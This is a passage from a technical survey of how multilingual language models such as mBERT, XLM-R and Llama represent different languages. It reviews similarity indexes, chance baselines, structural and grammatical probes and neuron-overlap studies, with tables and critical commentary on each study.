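CKA can also fail to detect similarity between languages. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian that differed only in how they normalised their vectors. After fine-tuning on English XNLI, all three scored 72% on French. But in one version, CKA between languages dropped to around zero from layer 6 onward, and it did so again when they retrained that version from a different starting point. Retrieval in those layers still picked the French translation out of 10,000 sentences more than half the time, and PWCCA and SVCCA gave similarity scores of about 0.5 to 0.8.

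Del and Fishel proposed a simpler index, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). Here a neuron is one entry of the vector, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are its values across the sentences in each language:

$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_i)\right|.$$

ANC requires both sets of vectors to come from the same model, since the first neuron of one model doesn't correspond to the first neuron of another, but it is sensitive to rotation. It is 0 for English and the rotated language C, which agrees with the failure of the probe. On the version of XLM-R on which CKA failed, ANC showed similarity continuing into the deeper layers.

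The absolute value is harder to defend. Del and Fishel argue that the next layer can use a negative weight to reverse a negative correlation, but the same weight applies to both languages, so it would reverse both and leave the correlation negative. ANC would therefore treat grammatical number as perfectly aligned even in the earlier example of a language that swaps the English singular and plural.

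### Decoder models

Del and Fishel used ANC and found the same rise and later decline in versions of XLM-R with up to 10.7 billion parameters and in XGLM decoders with up to 7.5 billion. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarises several studies that found a similar pattern, in which the middle layers are largely shared and the first and last layers keep more language-specific structure. However, Zhou and colleagues found that CKA between separate monolingual decoders barely changed with depth.

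*From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced NeuronXA, a retrieval score for decoder models. It uses the neurons inside each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and by default records only whether each neuron is active. In a decoder, each token's representation reflects only the text up to that point, so NeuronXA gives later tokens more weight when it averages over the sentence. A sentence counts as aligned if it and its translation are each other's nearest neighbours. The score is the proportion of aligned sentences, averaged over layers.

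In Llama-3.1-8B, alignment was highest in the middle layers and lowest near the input and output. Huang and colleagues suggest that the lower layers convert different languages into a common form and the upper layers convert it back into the words of a particular language. Alignment scores ranged from 0.84 for Italian and French to 0.18 for Italian and Uighur.

They then tested whether a language's alignment with English predicts how well the model performs in that language. With 100 sentence pairs per language, the average correlation across nine models was 0.96 for three multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.85 for two tests of cross-lingual transfer. The next table compares NeuronXA with other indexes on seven of the models. MEXA is a similar retrieval score that uses ordinary hidden states.

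| Index | Correlation with benchmark accuracy | Correlation with transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| MEXA | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| SVCCA | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| ANC | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| NeuronXA | 0.95 | 0.86 |

NeuronXA's advantage over ANC is small. The high correlations make NeuronXA a useful predictor, but they don't show that alignment causes better performance, because a language with more training text is likely to have both better alignment and better benchmark scores. In a more demanding comparison, *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) finds that CKA at the last layer is a much better predictor than linguistic similarity of how well examples in one language help with a task in another.

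Alignment and behaviour can also develop separately. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) measured how consistent a model's factual answers were between languages with the same script. Consistency reached 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion training tokens and then changed little, while the alignment of the model's representations kept developing throughout training.

### How much similarity is due to chance?

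A similarity score needs a baseline, which usually comes from shuffling one language's sentences so that each is paired with a sentence that isn't its translation. For Zhou and colleagues' models, shuffling lowered CKA from 0.78 to 0.17. *ContraSim* (2023) uses a similar comparison to test similarity indexes, checking whether they give a higher score to a batch of translations than to ten random batches.

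Zhou and colleagues argue that the gap between matched and shuffled pairs isolates the correspondence in meaning. This claim seems slightly too strong, because translations also tend to match in length, names and numbers, and shuffling breaks those matches too. An untrained model is a useful comparison because its random weights contain nothing learned about meaning, yet it still gives similar vectors to inputs that share many tokens. Any similarity it shows therefore comes from the text and the architecture. In a partial version of this test, Muller and colleagues reset mBERT's lower layers before fine-tuning. The similarity between English and Russian fell, so at least some of it depended on what those layers had learned.

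Researchers also need to adjust for anisotropy. They can compare translations with random pairs, use retrieval, or subtract the average vector before computing cosines. Subtracting one average for all languages removes the crowding they share. Subtracting each language's own average also removes the constant offset between languages, which may be part of the difference the researchers want to measure.

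Even CKA, which subtracts the averages, can be high for unrelated vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its chance level grows with the width d of the vectors relative to the number of sentences n. For random vectors with independent entries of equal variance, the chance level is roughly d/(n + d). At the width of Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4,096, this gives 0.80 for 1,012 sentences and 0.98 for 100. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but wider models can still score higher without being better aligned. The problem is worse for CCA, which can give perfect correlations on random data once d reaches n − 1.

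Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs many times, 200 in their experiments, and finding a threshold τ that chance scores exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

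$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If τ were 0.17, for example, a CKA of 0.78 would become 0.73. When the reported score is the maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the maximum again, so the threshold accounts for choosing the highest-scoring layer.

They tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's performance, which seemed to show that better models converge. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45. For a measure of how much two models' ten nearest neighbours for each item overlap, the correlation was still about 0.85 after calibration. Claims based on CKA that larger multilingual models align their languages better need the same calibration.

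The layers of a single model usually all have the same width, but the vectors may spread over more directions at some layers than at others, so the chance level of CKA can still change with depth. This problem affects NeuronXA much less. Its chance level with 100 sentence pairs is about 0.5% at any width, and its scores are also highest in the middle layers.

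## Does a probe trained on one language work on another?

Zero-shot probe transfer is the most direct test of shared directions, but the best-known early evidence of transfer came from a similar experiment that changed the model itself.

### Transfer after fine-tuning

Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT, training it together with an added classifier on labelled text in one language, and then tested it on other languages. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so successful transfer doesn't show that the two languages used the same directions beforehand. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so a probe's transfer is better evidence about the representations the model already had.

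Shared vocabulary explained little of mBERT's transfer. In named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations, a model could succeed by memorising word pieces, because names often look alike across languages. Pires and colleagues therefore compared mBERT with a BERT model trained only on English. The English model's scores depended directly on how many word pieces the names in the two languages shared, and they fell almost to zero between languages with different scripts. mBERT scored between 40% and 70% even on language pairs with almost no overlap.

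Results for part-of-speech tagging were more mixed. After fine-tuning on Urdu, mBERT tagged 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, even though Urdu is written in the Arabic script and Hindi in Devanagari. Fine-tuning on Hindi itself gave 97.1%. After fine-tuning on English, mBERT tagged 87.1% of Bulgarian words correctly but only 49.4% of Japanese words. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order explained the difference, since English and Bulgarian put the verb between the subject and the object (SVO) while Japanese puts it last (SOV). They grouped language pairs by word order and averaged the accuracy over all pairs in each group.

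| Fine-tuned on | Tested on SVO languages (%) | Tested on SOV languages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVO languages | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| SOV languages | 64.0 | 64.2 |

They concluded that transfer works best between languages with the same word order, but the averages support this only for SVO languages. SOV languages did slightly better with an SVO source than with another SOV language. The SOV group includes Basque, Hindi, Japanese and Tamil, which are unrelated, so sharing a verb position is evidently not enough to make one a good source for the others.

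mBERT also needs to have seen a language in the script of the test. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary Hindi and English, then tested it on sentences that mix the two. Accuracy was 86.6% with the Hindi words in Devanagari and 50.4% with the same words in Latin letters.

### The structural probe

Researchers often study syntax in a frozen model with the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced for English in 2019. The probe is trained to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat chased a mouse", "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chased", "the" depends on "cat", and "a" on "mouse". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" is 1 from "chased" and 2 from "mouse", and "the" is 4 from "a".

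The probe looks for a matrix B such that, after B transforms the vectors, the squared distance between two words approximates their distance in the tree:

$$\|Bh_i-Bh_j\|^2\approx d_T(w_i,w_j).$$

Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words in a treebank. The rows of B span what researchers call the syntactic subspace.

Suppose that "chased" is at (0, 0, 5), "cat" at (1, 0, 7) and "mouse" at (0, 1, 2), and that B keeps only the first two entries. The squared distances are then 1 from "chased" to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. Ordinary distances couldn't reproduce every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each is 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents, so every pair of dependents would have to be on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three. Squared distances only require the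 dependents to lie in perpendicular directions from the verb.

Researchers turn the predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The attachment score is the percentage of links that match the treebank, regardless of their direction and type.

A structural probe compares only words within the same sentence, so any offset shared by every word in a language cancels out. The probe can therefore transfer between languages even where the offset would move words across a classifier's decision boundary.

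### Syntax in eleven languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on mBERT in 11 languages. The probes worked best on layers 7 and 8 of the 12, and they did not improve when their subspace had more than about 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions. mBERT could therefore share a representation of syntax across languages even if most of its representation differed between them.

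They compared the probes with two baselines. One links each word to the next. The other applies the probe to a version of mBERT that keeps the original word-piece embeddings but has random weights in the layers above them.

| Probe trained on | Average attachment score (%) | Gain over the stronger baseline | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tested language | 76.8 | 22.0 | 100% |
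| All 11 languages together | 74.1 | 19.2 | 87% |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 | 70% |
| The best other language | 68.5 | 13.7 | 62% |
| Untrained mBERT | 52.9 | | |
| Links between neighbours | 47.9 | | |

Each gain is the improvement over the stronger baseline for that language, which is linking neighbouring words for Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, and the untrained model for the other seven. A probe trained on the tested language gains 22.0 points on average, and one trained on the other language that works best gains 13.7, or 62% as much.

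The best transferred probe achieves about 85% of the possible gain for Spanish and 84% for Latvian, but only 31% for Chinese (6.9 of 22.1 points) and 35% for English. English has close relatives in the sample and a very large Wikipedia, so a low share needn't mean that a language is distantly related to the others or short of text.

The 62% is also a best case, because Chi and colleagues chose the best source language for each target after seeing the test scores. Averaged over all ten possible sources, the attachment score was 60.7, only about 27% of the possible gain. Some transferred probes did worse than the baseline. Training on all ten other languages avoids having to choose a source and still recovers 70% of the gain, though that probe also learns from many more sentences.

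Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The average is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones. Between languages, the average ranged from 54° for French and Spanish to 62° for Czech and Chinese. When they ranked the languages by angle and by how well their probes transferred, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.78. One description of the calculation includes each language's comparison with itself, which comes first in both rankings and would inflate the correlation. The angles are also hard to judge without knowing how far apart the subspaces of two probes trained on different sentences in the same language would be.

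Chi and colleagues also tested whether the subspace depends on word order, using French, which places some adjectives before the noun and others after it. They took probes trained on languages that nearly always use one order and tested them on French adjectives in both positions. Probes from languages with the adjective first recovered 84% of the links for preceding adjectives and 86% for following ones. Probes from languages with the adjective last recovered 87% and 88%. The unfamiliar order evidently did little harm. However, adjectives usually stand next to their nouns, so simply linking neighbouring words might also do well.

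The subspace does carry some information about word order. Chi and colleagues subtracted each word's vector from that of the word it depends on and plotted the differences. Words with the same grammatical relation tended to cluster together across languages, although the probe was trained without labels for the relations. But adjectives that come before the noun clustered separately from those that come after it.

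### A rotation for each language

Some of the loss in transfer might arise because distant languages encode syntax in the same arrangement but along different directions. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, tested this by splitting B into a rotation and a set of weights:

$$\|\bar d\odot V^{\top}(h_i-h_j)\|^2.$$

V is an orthogonal matrix that rotates the space to set the axes, $\bar d$ is a list of weights that determine how much each axis counts, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

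They trained three versions of the probe on mBERT in nine languages. One gave each language its own rotation and weights, another shared only the weights, and the last shared both. With separate probes, the average rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances was 0.828. Sharing both lowered it by 0.015 on average. English and Finnish had no loss, but the correlation fell by 0.027 for Arabic, 0.032 for Basque and 0.039 for Chinese. Sharing the weights but giving each language its own rotation removed almost all of the loss.

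Limisiewicz and Mareček took this as a sign that the representations are isomorphic across languages, but the test is weak. Each language's rotation is learned from its own trees, so the languages only have to share the weights, meaning roughly how many directions encode syntax and how strongly. The rotations don't have to map words onto their translations.

The rotation also doesn't help without labelled sentences in the new language. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained on eight languages and tested on Chinese, the fully shared probe attached 52.9% of words correctly, compared with 34.4% for the version with an unlearned Chinese rotation. After training on 1,000 Chinese sentences, the version with the rotation was ahead, with 60.6% to the shared probe's 57.2%. With 1,000 sentences in Finnish or Arabic, the shared probe was still ahead.

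### What predicts transfer?

In the same experiments, the loss from sharing a probe was more closely related to a language's similarity to English in grammar and vocabulary structure than to the size of its Wikipedia. This comparison is fragile because it covers only nine languages. Larger studies mostly measure transfer after fine-tuning. *From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) found that mBERT and XLM-R transfer much worse to distant languages and to languages with little text. *Cross-Lingual Retrieval Augmented Prompt for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) summarises these findings as showing that transfer depends on the amount of pretraining text in the target language and its similarity to the source.

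How much each factor matters depends on the task. In *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Dolicki and Spanakis (2021) fine-tuned XLM-R on every available source language for three tasks. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and three kinds of distance between the source and target languages.

| Task | Syntactic distance | Geographic distance | Genealogical distance |
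| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Named-entity recognition | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Natural language inference | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.10 |

These correlations are all modest, and the best source language also changed with the task. For Bulgarian, the best source was French for tagging, Russian for named entities and Thai for inference.

Dolicki and Spanakis predicted accuracy much better from individual grammatical features than from overall syntactic distance. For tagging, the typical prediction error fell from 10 percentage points to about 4, and word-order features were the most useful group. But a language's features can also identify it, so the predictor may have partly learned which languages are easy sources or targets in general.

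Findings about lexical overlap also conflict. Dolicki and Spanakis note that Lin and colleagues (2019) found it to be one of the best predictors of transfer, whereas Pires and colleagues found little connection between the two in mBERT. The models Lin and colleagues used had no pretrained embeddings, so they had fewer ways to connect words that look different.

The predictors are also correlated. European languages tend to have more training text, share more words with English and have more similar grammar. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its fit. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), which studies tasks about word senses, found that the amount of pretraining text in the target language predicted transfer better than syntactic similarity did. The two were highly correlated, so the study gives little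 evidence that syntactic similarity has an effect of its own. Pairs such as Hindi and Urdu are more informative because their grammar is very similar but their scripts differ. Transfer between them succeeds, which shows that a common script isn't necessary.

Transfer often works better in one direction than the other, which distance between languages also can't explain. In Chi and colleagues' results, the baselines for English and Arabic are almost equal, at 57.4 and 57.1, but the English probe scored 65.3 on Arabic while the Arabic probe scored only 47.2 on English. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for probes that estimate a decoder model's confidence in its answers. Transfer was best between closely related languages with the same script and worst to the most distant language, but probes trained on that language did not necessarily transfer badly to the others.

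*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) calls linguistic proximity an inconsistent predictor of transfer and cites evidence that similarity between a model's internal representations of different languages tracks transfer more closely. This similarity may predict transfer better because it reflects the combined effect of training text, vocabulary and grammar, but that also means it doesn't show how much each contributes.

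### Grammaticality in decoder models

Recent work has extended probe transfer to decoder models and to properties of whole sentences. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary English sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested the probes in six other languages, using sentences that people had judged acceptable or unacceptable. For Gemma-2-9B, the table gives the chance that the probe scores an acceptable sentence higher than an unacceptable one, so guessing would give 0.50. It also gives the same measure for the model's own probability for each sentence, adjusted for length.

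| Language | English-trained probe | Sentence probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The probe beats probability in every language, but with scores between 0.65 and 0.73, it is far from reliable. On pairs of sentences that differed only minimally, probability did slightly better than the probe in Dutch. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English in pretraining.

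Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and classified new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. They fitted the probe on English and tested it on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese in five models. The English probes succeeded on slightly fewer tests than probes fitted on the language being tested in the two Llama models, but on far fewer in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

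Li and Kim suggest that multilingual training produces a shared encoding, citing the Llama models. Qwen3-4B counts against this explanation, since its training was also highly multilingual. Another possible explanation is the choice of layer, since Li and Kim examined only the final one.

### Problem difficulty and depth

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate about 4,000 competition mathematics problems into 20 languages. Each problem had a difficulty score based on how often people solved it. At each layer of four decoder models, they trained a linear probe to predict difficulty in one language and tested it on unseen problems in all 21 languages. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty, at the best layer for each pair of languages.

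| Model | Layers | Same-language score | Average best layer | Transfer score | Average best layer for transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.82 | 30.1 | 0.78 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.81 | 22.6 | 0.77 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.80 | 12.1 | 0.76 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.85 | 14.3 | 0.78 | 8.6 |

Civelli and colleagues describe an early, shared representation of difficulty that later layers make specific to each language. Here "early" can mean near the middle of the network, where transfer in Llama-3.1-8B peaks. In Qwen3-8B, even the same-language probes peak before the middle.

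The transfer scores may be high partly because translated problems keep the same numbers and formulas. A probe that relied on these would transfer without any shared concept of difficulty. The scores also can't be compared directly with Chi and colleagues' 62%, which measures gains over a baseline. Dividing 0.78 by 0.82 gives 95%, but if a baseline scored 0.60, transfer would recover only about 82% of the gain over that baseline.

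In Llama-3.1-8B, using the best layer for same-language probes lowers the transfer score by 0.177, while using the best layer for transfer lowers the same-language score by only 0.014. A constant offset between languages can't cause the loss in transfer, because it would shift every prediction equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The late-layer probes must therefore rely on directions that work less well in other languages. The late layers could still contain a shared direction, if training favored another that was slightly more accurate in the probe's own language. Training one probe on several languages, as Chi and colleagues did for syntax in mBERT, would help test this at layer 30.

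## Are gender, number, case and subjecthood encoded the same way across languages?

A mathematics problem is about equally hard in Finnish and French, so a probe for difficulty has the same target in both languages. A probe for a grammatical feature may not, because treebanks in many languages use the labels "feminine" and "nominative", but these can stand for quite different things.

Number varies least across languages. Most of the languages in these experiments distinguish one from more than one, although Arabic and Slovenian also have a dual for exactly two. Gender sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of articles, adjectives and other words. Spanish has two classes and Russian has three. For most objects, the class has little to do with meaning; the moon is feminine in Spanish and masculine in German. Case marks a noun's role in the sentence, but languages assign it by different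 rules. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) explains that the Georgian word for "child" can take any of three endings as a subject, depending on the form of the verb.

### Transitive and intransitive subjects

Languages even differ in what counts as a subject. "The lawyer chased the dog" has a transitive subject (A, for agent) and an object (O), while "The lawyer laughed" has only an intransitive subject (S). Speakers need to tell A from O, but S is alone in its clause, so languages with case usually reuse the form of A or O for it. English pronouns follow a nominative–accusative system, which groups S with A, as in "she laughed" and "she chased him". Basque has an ergative–absolutive system, which groups S with O, as if English speakers said "her laughed".

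This rule is called the language's morphosyntactic alignment. Some languages, such as Hindi, mix the two systems. According to *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), a Hindi subject takes the marker "ne" only if the clause is transitive and the verb is perfective, meaning that it presents the action as completed.

A transitive sentence contains no S, so on its own it can't show how the language treats S. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) used this fact to test mBERT. They trained probes to distinguish A from O in transitive sentences, then applied them to S nouns, which were not in the training data. For each of 24 languages they used 1,012 A nouns and 1,012 O nouns, the most available in the Basque treebank. They excluded pronouns and analysed the subjects of passive verbs separately. The probes had a hidden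 layer of 64 units, so the boundary between the two groups could be curved.

In-language accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10, where it exceeded 90% for most languages. The probes labelled most S nouns as A, but they labelled a higher share of A nouns that way. This gap was largest for Basque, Hindi and Urdu, the three languages in the sample with ergative or partly ergative systems.

That result could reflect word endings alone. A Basque S noun has the same case as an O noun, so a probe that detected only the ergative ending would also group S with O. Testing across languages largely removes this problem, since English nouns have no such ending. At layer 10, accuracy averaged 82.6% over all pairs of training and test languages and exceeded 90% for some pairs. The probes trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu were more likely than the others to label S nouns in other languages as O. Papadimitriou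 and colleagues estimated the difference in probability at about 0.11.

A probe can therefore transfer well and still reflect the grammar of its training language. Suppose mBERT arranged English and Basque nouns along the same line from object-like to subject-like, with transitive subjects at 10 in both languages. If English objects were at 0, an English probe might put its boundary at 5. If Basque objects were at 4, a Basque probe might put its boundary at 7. Both probes would correctly separate transitive subjects from objects in both languages. But the English probe would classify an English intransitive subject at 6 as a subject, while the Basque probe would classify it as an object.

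The evidence for the shared direction is much stronger than the evidence about ergativity. Any constant offset between languages along this direction would move the boundary, whether or not it had anything to do with case. Hindi, Urdu and Basque all shift the same way, as expected if ergativity matters, but Hindi and Urdu have such similar grammars that they hardly count as independent evidence. A less accurate probe would also label more S nouns as O, because most S nouns fall on the A side of the boundary, and Basque was difficult for the probes.

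Even the Basque probe didn't consistently classify S as O. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to nominative languages dominating mBERT's training text. Ergative forms can be rare even in languages that have them. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* counts over 24 nominatives for every ergative.

### Subjects by degrees

In "The lawyer was chased by a cat", the lawyer is the grammatical subject but doesn't do the chasing. The probes gave no clear classification of such passive subjects, even at layers where they separated A from O well. At layer 10, nouns for people and animals were also 16% more likely to receive the label A than inanimate nouns in the same role. Nominative or ergative case raised the probability of the label A by 15%.

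The probes were evidently detecting something closer to a typical agent than to a grammatical subject. This makes the successful transfer less surprising, since who did what to whom is part of a sentence's meaning, which translation preserves. Animacy can't be the whole explanation, because a noun's role still affected the label when animacy was held constant.

It may also explain why S nouns fell between A and O even in nominative languages. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) describes a linguistic theory in which the subject of a verb like "laugh" has the same underlying status as a transitive subject, while the subject of a verb like "melt" has the same status as an object. Papadimitriou and colleagues grouped all intransitive verbs together. Separating the two kinds would show whether the "melt" subjects account for most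 of the S nouns labelled as O.

### When the labels don't match

Papadimitriou's labels depend on a noun's role, which makes them fairly comparable across languages. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) used the treebanks' own labels for part of speech, gender, number, case and many other features. Their linear probes predicted all of a word's labels at once, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each. They trained probes on seven languages and tested them on six others, scoring each label by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect F1 is 1.

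Probes using layer 6 of mBERT identified nouns well in the new languages, and verbs only slightly less well. Every probe identified adjectives poorly in Chinese, and even more poorly in Tagalog and Yoruba. Shapiro and colleagues concluded that mBERT represents nouns as a category that extends across languages, but doesn't connect the adjectives of these three languages to those of the others.

The conclusion about adjectives goes further than the evidence supports. No probes were trained on the six test languages, so no in-language score shows whether mBERT distinguishes adjectives in Yoruba at all. The Tagalog test set had only 55 sentences. For Chinese, the adjective label is debatable, since words such as "tall" can act as the predicate without a verb "to be" and some linguists class them as verbs.

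Nominative case transferred badly, with F1 scores between 0 and 0.62 in the new languages. It was also a problem when Shapiro and colleagues trained a single probe on six languages.

| Language | F1 for nominative, probe trained on this language | F1 for nominative, probe trained on six languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afrikaans | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Croatian | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.89 | 0.80 |
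| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Turkish | 0.79 | 0.65 |

In the Spanish treebank, only pronouns carry the nominative label, while in the Turkish one nouns, adjectives and verbs can carry it too. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that this variation led mBERT to encode nominative case separately in different languages. But the labels could cause the failure even if mBERT encoded case the same way across languages. Finnish subject nouns are normally labelled nominative and Spanish ones never are, so if mBERT gave two such nouns identical vectors, no probe could label both correctly. This seems the more likely explanation for much of the failure, given how well Papadimitriou's probes transferred.

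Pooling languages helped where the labels were more consistent. On Tagalog verbs, the six-language probe scored 0.90, while no probe trained on one language scored above 0.79. Probes also transferred well between related languages. The Hebrew probes did best on Arabic, although the two languages use different scripts. The Croatian probe scored 0.95 on the Slovenian conditional, but the two languages share the conditional auxiliary "bi", so recognising that word would be enough.

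### Do languages use the same neurons?

Another approach is to find which neurons (entries of the vector) carry a category in each language, then count how many the languages share. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) did this for 14 categories in 43 languages. For each category and language, it selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer of mBERT and of two sizes of XLM-R.

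Selecting them is harder than it sounds. There are far too many sets of 50 neurons to try them all. Even adding one neuron at a time would take more than 37,000 probes for a single category in one language, if each candidate set needed a new probe. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, solved this by training one probe that works with any set C of neurons. The probability it assigns to a value π, such as "plural", is an average over all possible sets:

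$$p_\theta(\pi\mid h)=\sum_{C}p_\theta(\pi\mid h,C)\,p(C).$$

The sum has $2^{768}$ terms for mBERT, so they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

$$\log p_\theta(\pi\mid h)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{C\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(\pi,C\mid h)\big]+H(q).$$

Here q is a distribution over sets of neurons. The version used for the 43 languages gives each neuron its own probability of inclusion. Each training step draws a few sets from q, replaces the neurons outside each set with zeros, and adjusts both the probe and the inclusion probabilities. The entropy term H(q) discourages q from settling on one set too early. After training, the set of 50 is built without retraining, by repeatedly adding the neuron that most improves predictions on held-out words.

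Two random sets of 50 neurons from 768 have about 3.3 in common on average. The observed average for two languages was about 10, or 20% of the 50. Stańczak and colleagues calculated how often random sets would overlap at least as much as each pair of languages did, then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when more pairs are tested. Random sets would overlap by 10 or more neurons less than once in a thousand pairs, but that isn't rare enough to meet the threshold when hundreds of pairs are tested. The table gives the percentage of language pairs that met it.

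| Category | Language pairs | mBERT (%) | XLM-R base (%) | XLM-R large (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Comparison | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 |

Number is the clearest example of sharing. Comparison, as in "tall" and "taller", has a higher percentage in XLM-R base, but that percentage is nine pairs out of only ten. Categories with more possible values generally overlapped less, which may partly explain the low figures for case. Overlap was also greater between closely related languages and for languages with more training text.

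Stańczak and colleagues also concluded that larger models share fewer neurons, because the average overlap was lower in XLM-R large than in the base version. That comparison is unreliable because some reduction is expected by chance. The large model's vectors have 1,024 entries, so two random sets of 50 share only about 2.4 on average. For number and part of speech, more pairs passed the test in the large model.

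Two languages could use the same neurons for number but encode it differently, for example by reversing the values for singular and plural. Some neurons may also be informative about almost everything. Comparing the neurons for number in English with those for gender in Spanish would show how much of the overlap between languages is specific to a category.

### Subtracting one language from another

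Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, tested for shared encoding by removing one language's information and checking whether probes then failed in other languages. Their 25 features describe whole languages, such as whether a language has definite articles or where it puts case endings, rather than the gender or number of individual words. They trained each probe on sentences from up to seven languages and tested it on a close relative of each, for example training on Portuguese and testing on Spanish. Then they subtracted the average Spanish vector, which captures much of what identifies a text as Spanish, from the sentence representations of every other test language.

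Accuracy fell mainly in languages that had the same feature value as Spanish. For definite articles in mBERT, it fell by an average of 62 percentage points in those languages and rose by 2 points in the rest. For the position of case endings, it fell by 30 points in those languages and did not change in the rest. Choenni and Shutova concluded that languages with the same value encode it jointly.

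The same pattern could arise without any joint encoding of grammar. A linear probe might place languages with articles at +1 and the others at −1, with its boundary at 0. Subtracting the Spanish average lowers every score by 1. Languages with articles end up on the boundary, where the probe fails, and the others move to −2, where it still classifies them correctly. The same would happen if the researchers had split the languages into two arbitrary groups and the probe had learned which languages were in each. Their probes had a hidden layer, so the arithmetic is only approximate, but repeating the experiment with arbitrary groups would be an important check.

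One of their own results fits this explanation. For yes-or-no questions, the probe wrongly classified Spanish as a language that uses a question particle. Subtracting the Spanish average then lowered accuracy in the languages that do use one, so the effect matched the probe's classification rather than Spanish grammar.

### Gender as grammar and as meaning

A gender probe might transfer between languages because it detects meanings that are often associated with a gender. *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024) used a language model to generate adjectives describing nouns in ten languages, translated the adjectives into English, and trained classifiers to predict each noun's gender from them. Classifiers trained on nine languages did better than chance on the tenth, even though their input included neither the noun nor its article.

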